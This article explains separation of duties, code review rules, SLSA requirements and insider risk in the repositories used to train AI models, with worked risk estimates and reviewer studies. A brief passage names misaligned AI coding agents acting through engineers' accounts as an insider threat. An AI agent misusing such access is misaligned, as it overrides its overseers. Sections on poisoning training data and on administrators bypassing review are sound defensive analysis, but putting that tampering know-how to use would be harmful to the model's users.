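# Separation of duties and insider risk in the repositories behind AI models

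## How a change reaches a model, and who can make it

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. For example, a bank may not let the clerk who prepares a large payment also release it. In software, it usually means that one person writes a change, another approves it, and neither controls the approval rules. This matters for AI because a company builds and runs a model from files, and altering a few lines in the right file can change how the model behaves for everyone who uses it. Developers keep many of those files in a repository, a collection of files whose history the program Git records. A code host, such as GitHub or GitLab, stores the repository and enforces rules about who may change what.

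An insider here is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, by choice or under pressure. Such a person threatens a model's integrity. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) define integrity to mean that nobody has secretly modified the model's weights, its training data, or the systems that train and run it. They consider insiders a moderately likely source of such tampering, behind nation-states, and note that the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. They also think integrity gets too little attention compared with the theft of weights.

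In a hypothetical team of 20 people who can write code in one repository, three are administrators, who can change access rights, branch rules or history. The other 17 can approve each other's work, but they cannot change the rules.

### What counts as the model

Someone can change a model's behaviour in other places as well as in its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. People often mean the weights when they say "the model".

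| Part | What it does | Where it usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Prepares the data and computes the weights | Git |
| Configuration | Sets which data, filters and settings a training run uses | Mostly Git, as short text files; some values come from whoever starts the run |
| Training data | Supplies the text, images and examples the model learns from | Bulk storage outside Git; Git may hold a list of locations or checksums |
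| Weights | Turn an input into an output | Bulk storage outside Git |
| System prompt | Gives the deployed model standing instructions before a user's message | Git at some companies, a settings service or database at others |
| Serving code | Loads the weights, adds the system prompt and returns answers | Git |

The last column describes common practice, but companies differ. Files are split between the repository and other storage mostly because of their size. Git keeps every version of every file, and developers normally copy the whole history to their own machines, which works well for text but badly for terabytes of data. So the repository holds the instructions for making a model, while most of the model's bulk is stored elsewhere, where the code host's rules don't apply.

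That gap matters because Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main route of attack. An outsider can plant bad text on public websites and hope that a developer collects it. Tampering with the smaller, mostly private datasets that developers use later to shape the model's behavior generally requires inside access. Whoever has that access can also read the filtering code and learn what it lets through. A change to a data filter is therefore a good example to follow, since the filter is code stored in Git that controls data kept outside it.

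### From an engineer's machine to a deployed model

Suppose one of the 17 wants to drop web pages that consist mostly of repeated lines. The change is harmless and routine. It takes about thirty lines of training code and one line of configuration that switches the filter on.

An engineer edits the files on her own machine and records the result as a commit. According to Git's handbook, a commit holds a pointer to a snapshot of the files, the author's name and email address, a message, and pointers to the commit or commits directly before it, called its parents. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a long string of characters computed from the commit's contents. Those contents include the parents' hashes, so altering an old commit would change the identifier of every commit built on top of it, and anyone holding an earlier copy could notice. The name and email address are weaker evidence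 because they come from the engineer's own settings, which is one reason some teams also ask for cryptographic signatures.

Her commit sits on a branch. The handbook describes a branch as "a lightweight movable pointer" to a commit, though newcomers tend to picture a separate copy of the code. The pointer is a tiny file containing one 40-character hash, and each new commit moves it forward. A repository can contain hundreds of commits that have no effect because the main branch does not lead to them. If the company trains only from the branch called main, controlling the training code means controlling who can move main's pointer, and under what conditions.

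She first needs permission when she pushes her commits, which means uploading them to the code host. Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* that Git itself has no rules about who may write to which part of a repository. The code host supplies those rules. It authenticates her account and checks whether that account may push to the branch, so all the rules depend on the host's own security. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework for protecting software on its way from author to user, gives the example of the programming language PHP. Attackers compromised the project's self-hosted Git server and injected two malicious commits. SLSA's remedy is a better-protected host.

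Main is a protected branch, which can be changed only under set rules, so the host would reject a direct push from her. She pushes her own branch and opens a pull request (GitLab calls it a merge request), which lets others inspect her proposed change before it enters main. The pull request shows the lines she added and removed, and automated tests run on the change. A colleague reads the thirty lines and asks how the filter treats song lyrics, which often deliberately repeat lines. She adds an exception, and the colleague approves.

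This kind of inspection suits text. A reviewer can read the code for a filter in ten minutes, but nobody can read a dataset or a file of weights that way. SLSA requires a code host to display changes to plain text in readable form, but only recommends an understandable presentation for other files.

The host then merges the branch, typically by creating a commit with two parents, one from main and one from her branch, and moving main's pointer to it. The filter is now part of the official training code, although no model has changed yet.

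The merge sets off the build pipeline, the automated jobs that test, package, train or deploy from a repository. One job runs the filter over the raw data and writes a cleaned dataset to bulk storage. Later an engineer starts a training run, which uses the merged code, the configuration and the cleaned data, and may take weeks. At intervals the run saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights at that point. The team tests several checkpoints and picks one to deploy. The serving code loads it and adds the system prompt, and users begin talking to a model trained without the repetitive pages.

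Banerjee and Aarne observe that developers routinely record the model's error on held-out data at each checkpoint, so crude damage to the weights would show up as a sudden jump. They worry more about someone swapping in a complete set of weights trained elsewhere, and recommend signing checkpoints and verifying checksums at each stage to guard against it.

SLSA distinguishes two kinds of integrity in such a journey. Source integrity means that the accepted code reflects what its producer intended and that nobody altered it afterwards. Build integrity means that the product came from that code, by the intended process. SLSA was designed for software packages, and in the filter's journey the training run takes the place of the build. The comparison is imperfect because a team can often repeat an ordinary build in minutes to check the result, but few teams would repeat a large training run for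 that purpose.

A change to the data filter is also harder to undo after training. If the team finds the fault before training, it reverts the commit and loses an afternoon of work. After training, reverting the commit fixes the code but doesn't change the weights, so the team has to return to a checkpoint from before the bad data or train again. A faulty system prompt is easier to undo because the next deployment can replace it, but it also reaches users much sooner.

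### Authors, approvers and administrators

The engineer was the author of the filter and her colleague was the approver. These are roles in a single change, so the two may swap them next week. An administrator, however, keeps their power whether or not anyone is proposing a change.

SLSA has defined roles for this since version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) released in November 2025 with a new Source Track, a set of requirements for writing, reviewing and managing source code. SLSA's *Source* distinguishes the following:

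- An **administrator** is a human who can perform privileged operations on one or more projects, such as modifying the change history or the security policies of a project or a whole organisation.
- A **trusted person** is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes.
- A **trusted robot** is automation that the organisation has authorised to act in explicitly defined contexts, and whose identity and code no one can influence unilaterally.
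- An **untrusted person** has limited access. They may be able to read the source, propose changes and even review them, but they may not approve changes or perform privileged actions.

All 20 team members are trusted persons, and 3 are also administrators. A researcher from another department who can read the repository and suggest fixes is an untrusted person because of her limited permissions. The pipeline should be a trusted robot, but it doesn't meet SLSA's definition if any one engineer can rewrite its job files alone. Putting those files under the same review as the training code fixes this.

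SLSA lets the same trusted person write some changes and approve others. It separates these duties within each change through the two-party rule, which requires two different trusted persons to agree to the change. The table assumes that the main branch requires one approval and shows how far one person can take a change alone with each combination of roles.

| Roles one person holds | What they can do alone | What they need from someone else |
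|---|---|---|
| None (untrusted person) | Read the code, propose a change, comment on one | Approval and merging |
| Author | Write commits, push a branch, open a pull request | Approval |
| Approver | Approve a colleague's change or ask for corrections | A change to approve |
| Author and approver, never of the same change | Any of the above; merge once a colleague has approved | A partner for every change |
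| Author and approver of the same change | Take a change from laptop to main | Nothing |
| Administrator who does not write code | Change branch rules and access rights | An author, unless they give themselves write access |
| Author and administrator | Write a change and lift the rule that would stop it | Nothing, unless a further control binds administrators |

The 17 belong in the fourth row and the 3 administrators in the last. Separation of duties is therefore enforced for most of the team, but for the administrators it depends on their own restraint unless something else constrains them.

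GitHub's standard roles give every repository administrator the ability to author changes too. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five roles, from Read through Triage, Write and Maintain to Admin. Someone with Write can push changes, approve and merge pull requests, and edit and run the automated workflows. Only Admin can manage branch rules or merge into a protected branch without an approving review. Because Admin also includes everything Write allows, a team that wants an administrator who can't author changes has to use custom roles or separate accounts.

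The count of three may also be too low. Every owner of a GitHub organisation has admin access to all its repositories, even ones they have never opened. People with the Maintain role can push to protected branches under GitHub's older branch protection, though not under its newer rulesets. Deploy keys give machines access to a repository, and GitHub warns that anyone who holds the private half of a key can keep using it after leaving the organisation, with write access if the settings allow. A team that wants to know who can alter its model should list owners, maintainers and keys alongside its named administrators, and replace the keys when someone who held them leaves.

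Yelgundhalli and colleagues criticise code hosts for giving the power to set rules to a small set of privileged users who can each act alone. They also object that a repository's owner cannot sign in without the owner's privileges. An administrator therefore has the same powers when fixing a typo as when rewriting the branch rules, and anyone who steals the login gets all of them. Their system, gittuf, lets one person use separate credentials for each role and can require several people to agree to a policy change.

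### Malice, coercion, theft and error

Official definitions of an insider are broader than the one given at the start. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) uses nearly the same words. Both definitions include former staff, which makes them relevant to the problem of the forgotten deploy key, and neither requires bad intent. For a repository, it helps to separate four cases.

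Malicious insiders intend harm, usually for personal gain or because of a grievance, according to CISA. Some collude with an outside party, which has often recruited them. SLSA gives the example of a contractor for the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap who had access to the repository and pushed a commit that redirected funds to themselves. A second reviewer could have caught it. At AI companies, Banerjee and Aarne worry about junior engineers, who have hands-on access to training pipelines and weights without much visibility, and about executives, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need.

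A coerced insider acts deliberately but under pressure, such as blackmail or an order from a superior. CISA's list of insider types has no separate heading for coercion, but Alger (2026) quotes Aviv Nahum, head of the firm Above Security, as saying an insider can be "malicious, careless, compromised, coerced". Pressure works best on someone who can carry out the demand alone, so the three administrators are more attractive targets than the other 17.

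An outsider who steals an employee's password, logged-in session or key can do whatever the employee can do for as long as the access lasts. The employee may have done nothing worse than click on a link. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA) classes phishing as an unintentional insider threat, and CISA treats a click on a phishing attachment as an accident. That makes sense for a personnel department, which has to decide how to treat the employee. For the repository, the threat is now the thief, and the remedies are technical, such as logins that resist phishing and separate accounts for administrative work.

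Honest mistakes are probably the most common of the four. For example, the engineer could have written her condition backwards, so that the filter kept the repetitive pages and removed the rest. *Malicious Insider Threats*, an overview of the subject, separates honest mistakes from negligence because mistakes call for better training or procedures, while negligence calls for better engagement at work.

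AI systems fit these categories poorly. CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on 9 September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive people but does not assess its role in insider incidents more broadly. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents as a separate threat from human insiders. But a coding agent that can push commits and open pull requests has an author's powers, and if it works through an engineer's account, it also has that account's other permissions.

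The four human cases can be impossible to tell apart in the repository. The reversed filter is the same thirty lines under the same engineer's name whether she was tired, bribed or threatened, or was asleep while someone else used her account. An investigation might establish the motive months later, but the branch rules have to work before then, based on the change itself.

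## What a second person adds: the principle and the arithmetic

A rule that two people must agree to a change works even when nobody knows the author's motive. The idea is much older than software, and banks and armed forces have long used it under the name "two-man rule". It seems to have entered the computer security literature in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. They credited one of these, separation of privilege, to Roger Needham, who had pointed out in 1973 that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. If different people hold the two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder gave bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as examples.

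Each part of that phrase matches a threat to a repository. An engineer's honest mistake is an accident, a phished password involves deception, and a malicious insider commits a breach of trust. But the two keys only guard against all three if different people hold them. A login that asks for a password and a code from a phone also needs two keys, but the same engineer carries both, so her account is harder to steal but she can still make a mistake or misuse it on her own.

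In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney applied the principle to business records, in a paper that compared military and commercial security. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes a three-day meeting held that October in response to the paper. Clark and Wilson named two mechanisms against fraud and error. Well-formed transactions, which let people change data only through approved procedures, keep the records consistent with one another, and separation of duty keeps them consistent with events outside the system. A purchasing system can check that an invoice adds up, but not that the goods arrived, so one person places the order and others check the invoice, confirm the delivery and authorise the payment. A buyer who invents an order then needs help from colleagues to get it paid.

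A repository has similar needs. The protected branch forces changes through one procedure, the pull request. But the code host can't check whether a data filter removes the pages its author meant to remove. The team relies on tests for that, and on a second reader who knows what the filter is for.

Requiring a different person for every step can be more than a task needs. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri suggest a looser rule for the purchase in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (2007). Under this rule, at least three people must take part in the four steps, and whoever places the order may not authorise the payment.

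### Static and dynamic separation

Under static separation, nobody holds both roles. In the team of 20, ten people might only write code and the other ten might only approve it. This is easy to check by comparing two lists of names, but it means half the team can no longer write code. Simon and Zurko, in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (1997), consider static separation too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to act in both roles. Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), imagine a supervisor who refuses to answer a customer's inquiry because company rules forbid supervisors to do clerical work.

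Under dynamic separation, a person may hold both roles but may not use both on the same change. Nash and Poland's version lets a user perform a step on an item if the user has authority for that kind of step and has performed no other step on that item. Sandhu's *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (1990) shows how a computer can enforce this by storing each item's history with the item. For example, Tom, a clerk, prepares a payment voucher, and the system records his name on it. Dick, a supervisor, approves it. If Tom then tries to issue the cheque, the system finds his name and blocks him, so another clerk, Harry, has to issue it. A supervisor may prepare a voucher in place of an absent clerk, but may not then approve it.

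A pull request works in much the same way. It records its author and everyone who approved it, and the host can compare the names before merging the change.

Even a team that thinks it has static separation needs to check who performed the earlier steps. Li and colleagues give the example of Bob, who orders goods. His employer then replaces his permission to order with permission to authorise payments, and he authorises payment for his own order without ever having held both permissions at once. Likewise, an engineer could open a pull request, move to a job that only involves reviewing, and approve her own change if the host checked only current roles. The host can prevent this by comparing the approver with the recorded author.

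In role-based access control (RBAC), an organisation attaches permissions to roles and then assigns people to the roles. The American standard for RBAC includes a constraint, often called dynamic separation of duty, that stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in one session. Simon and Zurko list it as the simplest dynamic form. Li and colleagues object that it doesn't separate duties at all, since one person can do half the task in one session, log out, and do the other half in the next. They seem right about a determined insider, but the constraint does limit what someone can do with a single stolen session.

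Separate accounts for administrative work have the same limit. They help against a thief who has only the everyday login, but not against the administrator, who has both. Simon and Zurko recommend grouping all the accounts that belong to one person, so that the system separates duties between people.

Nash and Poland also describe the RGL250, a hand-held device that banks used to authenticate payment instructions. A clerk could enter a payment without logging in, but two officers, one from each of two groups with no members in common, then had to approve it under their own passwords. An officer who had also entered the payment would still have needed the other officer's approval, so the device never had to compare author and approver. A team can copy this for its riskiest files by requiring two approvals from different people, so that at least two people take part even if the host records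 the wrong author.

Strict rules cause trouble when few people are at work. Nash and Poland warn that if only one authorised person is present over lunch and the system blocks them, staff will borrow passwords. Their solution is to let a colleague take over responsibility for an earlier step, much as one might cross out a signature on a form and sign again. In a repository, a colleague would adopt the engineer's commits as her own and the engineer would approve them. Two people would still have agreed, but the colleague would now be the real reviewer, so the protection would depend on whether she reads the code before adopting it.

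### The formal condition

Li and colleagues define static separation exactly. Suppose a task needs the permissions p₁ to pₙ, and the organisation wants at least k people to take part, where k is more than 1 and no more than n. Write P(u) for the set of permissions that person u holds. The system is safe if, for every group of k − 1 people,

P(u₁) ∪ … ∪ P(uₖ₋₁) does not contain all of {p₁, …, pₙ}.

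No group of fewer than k people may together hold every permission the task needs. In the purchasing example with k = 3, Alice can confirm deliveries and authorise payments, while Bob can place orders and check invoices. Neither can complete a purchase alone, but together they cover all four steps, so the system fails the test.

For a change to the main branch, the permissions are write, approve and merge, and k = 2. Groups of k − 1 then have one member, so the team only has to check whether each person holds all three permissions, which takes 20 checks. With k = 3 it would have to check 190 pairs, and with k = 4, 1,140 groups of three. Li and colleagues prove that the general problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case, but it stays easy for small values of k.

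Applied literally, the condition fails for the whole team. GitHub's Write role includes all three permissions, so each of the 17 ordinary engineers holds them. A rule against holding two conflicting roles can't help, because one role includes all three permissions. Li and colleagues warn against confusing the goal, which concerns permissions, with the usual means, which concerns roles. They add that roles that once met the goal may stop meeting it when someone changes what a role includes.

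The condition becomes useful when applied to one change at a time. Call the data filter c. Getting it into main takes three permissions: write(c), approve(c) and merge(c). If the host stops people from approving their own changes, the engineer who wrote c lacks approve(c). Her colleague can approve and merge c but didn't write it. The 17 therefore meet the condition for each change, as long as the host enforces the rule.

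### Permissions that people can grant themselves

The definition assumes that holding one permission never implies holding another, which is false for administrators. Suppose one of the three administrators writes the filter. Like any other author, she lacks approve(c), so she correctly passes a check of her current permissions. But she can also change the branch rules to remove the approval requirement, and then complete the task alone.

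Saltzer and Schroeder had noticed this problem in 1975. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could reach a file, they wrote, one should check whether he has access now, then whether he may change the list of people with access, then whether he may change who may change that list, and so on. The same procedure repairs the condition for a repository:

1. List the permissions each person holds now.
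2. Add every permission that the person could obtain, or make unnecessary, without anyone else's consent.
3. Repeat the second step until the list stops growing, and apply the condition to the result.

The lists for the 17 don't change. Each administrator's list grows to cover write, approve and merge, so the condition fails for k = 2. It fails even for an administrator who never writes code, if she can give herself write access.

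Automation needs the same treatment. If a program approves or merges changes, anyone who can rewrite it without a second person also holds its permissions. Sandhu thought that if software took over all three steps for a voucher, the separation should move to the people who write and install the software, so that no single programmer could modify the code for all three steps. Some people had argued instead that one program could do everything, provided that its programmer didn't run it.

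Saltzer and Schroeder also described a remedy for administrators called a prescript, a condition that someone must meet before changing an access list. In their examples, the system could log the change, delay it for a day, or hold it until another person requests the same change or a designated person gives a signal. Requiring a second person prevents an administrator from making the change alone. Logging and delay don't, though a delay gives colleagues a day to object if someone is watching. The prescript itself also needs protection, because an administrator who can remove it alone can then change the access list alone.

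### The running example in numbers

How much does the second person help? Suppose that in any year each of the 20 people has a 0.5% chance of turning malicious or losing control of an account, and that one person's trouble has no effect on another's. The figure is invented, and so are the others in this example. With "bad" as shorthand for either kind of trouble:

- P(nobody is bad) = 0.995²⁰ = 90.5%
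- P(at least one is bad) = 1 − 0.995²⁰ = 9.5%
- P(exactly one is bad) = 20 × 0.005 × 0.995¹⁹ = 9.1%
- P(two or more are bad) = 9.54% − 9.09% = 0.45%

If anyone could alter the model alone, the team should expect a bad actor with that power about once in ten years. If altering it always took two people, the team should expect a pair of bad actors with that power about once in 220 years.

Real reviewers miss things, so suppose that review catches 60% of harmful changes. Suppose also that a lone bad actor makes one attempt, and that two bad actors always cooperate and always succeed. The chance of a successful harmful change in a year is then

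0.4 × 9.09% + 0.45% = 4.1%.

Now let the 3 administrators bypass review. The chance that at least one of them is bad is 1 − 0.995³ = 1.49%, and in that case the attack succeeds. Otherwise, with probability 0.985, the result depends on the other 17. Exactly one of the 17 is bad with probability 17 × 0.005 × 0.995¹⁶ = 7.84%, and two or more are bad with probability 0.32%. The total is

1.49% + 0.985 × (0.4 × 7.84% + 0.32%) = 4.9%.

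With perfect review, the term for a lone bad engineer disappears:

1.49% + 0.985 × 0.32% = 1.8%.

The table adds two variants calculated in the same way.

| Review catches | People who can bypass it alone | Yearly chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Makes no difference | 9.5% |
| 60% | None | 4.1% |
| 60% | 3 | 4.9% |
| 80% | 3 | 3.4% |
| 100% | 3 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 1 | 0.9% |
| 100% | None | 0.45% |

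When review is mediocre, improving it reduces risk more than restricting administrators does. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% cuts the risk from 4.9% to 3.4%, while removing the administrators' bypass cuts it only to 4.1%. Restricting administrators matters more as review improves. With perfect review, administrators account for 1.5 of the remaining 1.8 percentage points, and reviewers can't reduce that share. Requiring a second person for every bypass would bring the total down to 0.45%.

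The example probably understates the administrators' share, because it gives everyone the same 0.5% chance although administrators are more attractive targets. If each administrator's chance were 2%, the three would contribute 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%, more than the whole 4.9% in the original calculation.

The 4.1% depends on two other assumptions. The first is that malicious colleagues cooperate, which may overstate the risk, since they may never find out about each other. If they never cooperated, the figure would fall to 3.9%, though a thief who has stolen two accounts doesn't need a partner. The second assumption, that an attacker gets only one attempt, matters more and may understate the risk. A lone insider who could try three times, with the same independent 40% chance each time, would succeed with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 78%. The 60% catch rate therefore gives much protection only if someone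 investigates a rejected harmful change rather than simply asking for a correction.

### When compromises are correlated

The 0.45% depends heavily on the assumption of independence. For any particular pair of colleagues, the chance that both are bad in the same year is 0.005 × 0.005, or 1 in 40,000. Suppose instead that when one of them is bad, the other has a 20% chance of being bad too. The chance for the pair is then 0.005 × 0.2, or 1 in 1,000, which is forty times higher. Such a link could easily exist if they use the same login service, receive the same phishing email, or answer to a manager who puts pressure on both.

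Suppose the team's 20 people form ten pairs, and the two members of a pair always go bad together. Each person's own chance of being bad in a given year is still 0.5%. The chance that anyone is bad drops from 9.5% to 1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 4.9%, but there are then always at least two bad actors, who can approve each other's changes. Perfect review with no bypass would therefore fail in 4.9% of years instead of 0.45%, about eleven times as often.

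A team could reduce this risk by not letting authors choose their reviewers. Simon and Zurko recount that Clark and Wilson suggested picking the people for an operation at random, so that a plan to collude would succeed only by chance. If the host picked one reviewer at random from the other 19 people and accepted nobody else's approval, it would pick a bad author's partner one time in 19. If each pair made only one attempt, the 4.9% would fall to about 0.3%. Random choice doesn't help if one event compromises everyone. For example, an attacker who takes over the company's login service can approve the change from the account of whichever reviewer the host picks.

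## Required review: what the rules enforce and what reviewers catch

The estimates for the team of 20 assumed that every change to main gets a review and that the review catches a certain share of harmful changes. A code host's settings can enforce the first assumption, but they can't make anyone read carefully. Experiments suggest that an ordinary reviewer often catches far less than the 60% in the example.

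### The settings and the gaps they close

On GitHub, administrators put the rules for the main branch in a ruleset, a named collection of rules for branches or tags. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes each rule. Administrators can also allow certain people to bypass a ruleset, and none of the protections below apply to them.

The most basic rule requires every change to go through a pull request. It stops an engineer with Write access from pushing her data filter straight to main, where colleagues would see it only if they happened to read the history. But the rule doesn't require anyone to approve the pull request, so she can merge it before anyone else has looked at it.

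A required number of approvals closes that gap. Only approvals from people with write permission count, which rules out the researcher from another department. GitHub also never lets people approve pull requests they opened, which is dynamic separation in Nash and Poland's sense.

A reviewer who objects can request changes, which blocks the merge until that reviewer approves. If the reviewer is away, anyone with write permission can dismiss the objection, apparently including the author of the change. GitHub lets a team restrict dismissal to named people, which seems wise for a repository used to train a model.

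Suppose the colleague approves the filter on Monday and the engineer pushes another commit on Tuesday. By default, Monday's approval still counts, and nobody has to read Tuesday's commit. If the team has chosen to dismiss stale approvals, GitHub stores Monday's diff (the lines added and removed) and cancels the approval when the diff changes. This creates some extra reading for reviewers, because harmless events, such as a related pull request merging into main, can also change the diff. With this setting on, GitHub also rejects a merge that someone builds on their own machine and pushes, unless it exactly matches the merge GitHub would have made.

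Dismissing old approvals when new commits are pushed doesn't help if the approver also wrote part of the change. GitHub treats whoever opened the pull request as its author, so a colleague could push commits to the same branch and then approve the result, without anyone else having agreed to those commits. A team can prevent this by requiring someone other than the last person to push to approve the latest push. GitHub presents this as a compromise for pull requests with many reviewers, since older approvals stay valid and only one other person has to look at the newest commits. It calls dismissal safer for teams that worry about someone adding unapproved content to an approved pull request. The two settings close different gaps, so a team has good reason to use both.

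All these rules treat the 17 engineers as interchangeable, so an engineer who maintains the company's website could approve the data filter without knowing what a training run needs. A team can name code owners for particular files and require an owner's approval for any pull request that changes them. If a file has several owners, approval from one is enough. A file without an owner gets no extra protection, and the list of owners is also a file in the repository, so it needs an owner too.

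For the riskiest files, a separate rule can require approvals from up to 15 teams, and up to ten from each. The AI team could require two approvals from its data group for any change to the filter directory. GitHub reads the file patterns in order, and a later exclusion can cancel an earlier match, so someone should test the list against the files that matter most.

Automated tests can also block a merge, but any person or program with write permission can report a test as passed. The ruleset can close this gap by naming the one app whose results count.

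### SLSA's two-party rule

SLSA has a requirement for two-party review that doesn't depend on one company's settings. It applies only at Source Level 4, the highest level of SLSA's Source Track. SLSA had postponed the requirement because its members couldn't agree on it, then took it up again in 2025 after concluding that no other control was as strong against many kinds of source code tampering. Large companies often adopt two-party review early, while a project with a single maintainer can hardly adopt it. SLSA therefore put the requirement at the top level so that small projects could still reach the first three.

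SLSA's rule requires two different trusted people to agree to a change, either the uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers. The filter meets the rule when its author and one colleague agree. An untrusted uploader needs two trusted reviewers, so if the researcher from another department proposes a fix, one engineer's approval is not enough.

The agreement has to cover the final revision, so any change made during the review needs review as well. It applies to only one context, such as one branch of one repository. Suppose a colleague approves the filter for a branch the team uses for small experiments, where a mistake wastes an afternoon. Moving the same lines to main needs a new review, because the company trains its product from main and a mistake there could waste weeks. SLSA leaves the exact definition of a context to each project and exempts well-understood automatic merges, such as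 the creation of a release branch.

The host must also show reviewers clearly the result of accepting the change. SLSA recommends that reviewers consider at least the security-relevant properties of the code. That wording was meant partly to reassure people who feared long arguments over variable names.

Level 4 lets an organisation permanently exempt a trusted robot from the two-person requirement. The robot might be a program that imports code from another repository, or Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside software that a project uses. Because the exception is only as safe as the robot, SLSA's definition excludes any robot that one engineer could alter alone.

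SLSA's source-tool is a trial program that determines which level a GitHub repository meets. For Level 4 it checks five settings, according to SLSA's description, which is based on the June 2025 release candidate. The table compares these settings with the requirements.

| SLSA's requirement | What source-tool checks on GitHub | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two trusted persons agree | Pull requests are compulsory; at least one approval | One approval is too few when an untrusted person proposes the change; requiring two fixes this |
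| They approve the final revision | New commits cancel old approvals; someone else approves the latest push | Whether the reviewer reads the new commits |
| Approval holds for one context | Nothing | Little in most cases, since a pull request has one target branch |
| Reviewers see a readable change | Nothing | Files that aren't plain text |
| No matching requirement | Code owners must approve | Files that have no owner |

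Source-tool is stricter than the rule in that it requires code owners, but it is looser about outside contributors. A team with experts on several parts of the code can also adopt an optional SLSA control that cancels every approval if anyone modifies a proposal after the experts have approved it. All the required reviewers must then approve the proposal again.

Even a perfect result from source-tool shows a customer only that the settings were on, and a reviewer who clicks "approve" after three seconds satisfies all five.

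### What reviewers find

Researchers have used known flaws to test reviewers since at least 2013, when one team hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven. More experienced reviewers weren't necessarily more accurate, and the developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) cites that result and adds a larger experiment. The researchers gave 146 people, most of them software developers, about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. For 80 of them, the code contained an SQL injection, a textbook flaw that lets someone alter a database command by typing part of a command into a form. For the other 66, the code accepted a number without checking its range, so an employee could gain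 by entering a negative one. The researchers told participants only that they wanted to improve code review.

Of the 80, 52 found the SQL injection. Only 14 of the 66 found the unchecked number, although checking input before using it would have prevented both flaws. The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, and invited them to look again. This time, 13 more people found the SQL injection and 7 more found the unchecked number. That left 45 people who had missed the unchecked number twice. Some of them had found a harmless bug, which the researchers had planted to check effort, and mistaken it for the vulnerability.

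The unchecked number is probably the better guide to how well reviewers would catch tampering with a data filter, because developers have seen many examples of SQL injection but few know what a sabotaged filter looks like.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) describes a second experiment, which tested whether instructions help reviewers. The researchers gave 150 people 160 lines of Java code for registering users of a web service. The code had two flaws: it wrote passwords and email addresses to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, which attackers can break quickly. One group received no special instructions, and another was told that the researchers were interested in security issues. Two more groups got the same message and a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items chosen to fit the code.

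The table gives the results without checklists. Its last column shows the running example, with three administrators who can bypass review, recalculated using each detection rate instead of the invented 60%.

| Experiment | Flaw | Told to look for security problems? | Found it | Yearly risk for the team of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | SQL injection | No | 52 of 80 (65%) | 4.5% |
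| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | Unchecked number | No | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7.9% |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | Passwords in a log | No | 1 of 33 (3%) | 9.3% |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | Passwords in a log | Yes | 19 of 41 (46%) | 6.0% |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | MD5 | No | 7 of 33 (21%) | 7.9% |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | MD5 | Yes | 25 of 41 (61%) | 4.8% |

With no review, the yearly risk was 9.5%. The invented 60% therefore applies to a reviewer who is looking for problems or who comes across a well-known flaw. For a reviewer reading normally, 20% may be more accurate.

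The eightfold effect of the instruction reported in the 2022 paper is a ratio of odds. Across both flaws, people found 12% without the instruction and 54% with it, where the second figure includes the groups that also had checklists. That is still a large gain from one sentence. The checklists added no significant improvement, even the short one written for that code.

Many people in the group without instructions said they had been looking at other things, such as the structure of the code, which helps explain why a sentence helped so much. Three said that finding such flaws wasn't their job, and one assumed "there would be some separate security assessment". Others didn't know that MD5 was weak, and a reminder can't fix that.

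Asking the question also seems to take less effort than adding reviewers. If reviewers succeeded or failed independently, four people without the instruction would be about as likely to find the MD5 flaw as one person with it. For the passwords in the log, it would take about 20 people, though that figure rests on a single success among 33. Real reviewers aren't independent, because they tend to share blind spots. A team could add the question to its pull request form, asking each reviewer whether the change could affect the model in a way the description doesn't mention.

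These percentages are only a rough guide to how reviewers at a company would do. The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code online, and a colleague who has worked on the filter for a year should do better. But the volunteers had only one change to read and no deadline. The flaws also looked like ordinary mistakes, while an insider can choose something less recognisable.

There is a little evidence on whether reviewers catch deliberate flaws. In the "hypocrite commits" case, a researcher tried to get vulnerabilities into Linux by submitting patches. SLSA's *Threats and mitigations* reports that two-person review caught most of them but not all. Linux has unusually expert reviewers, so most teams probably shouldn't expect to catch as many.

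Studies of whole projects have had mixed results on whether code review improves security. Braz and colleagues cite a study of more than three thousand open-source projects which concluded that code review reduces security bugs. They also cite a study of Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, that contradicts earlier findings that more reviews and reviewers help. In another study of Chromium, only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

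### Why changes to a model are harder to judge

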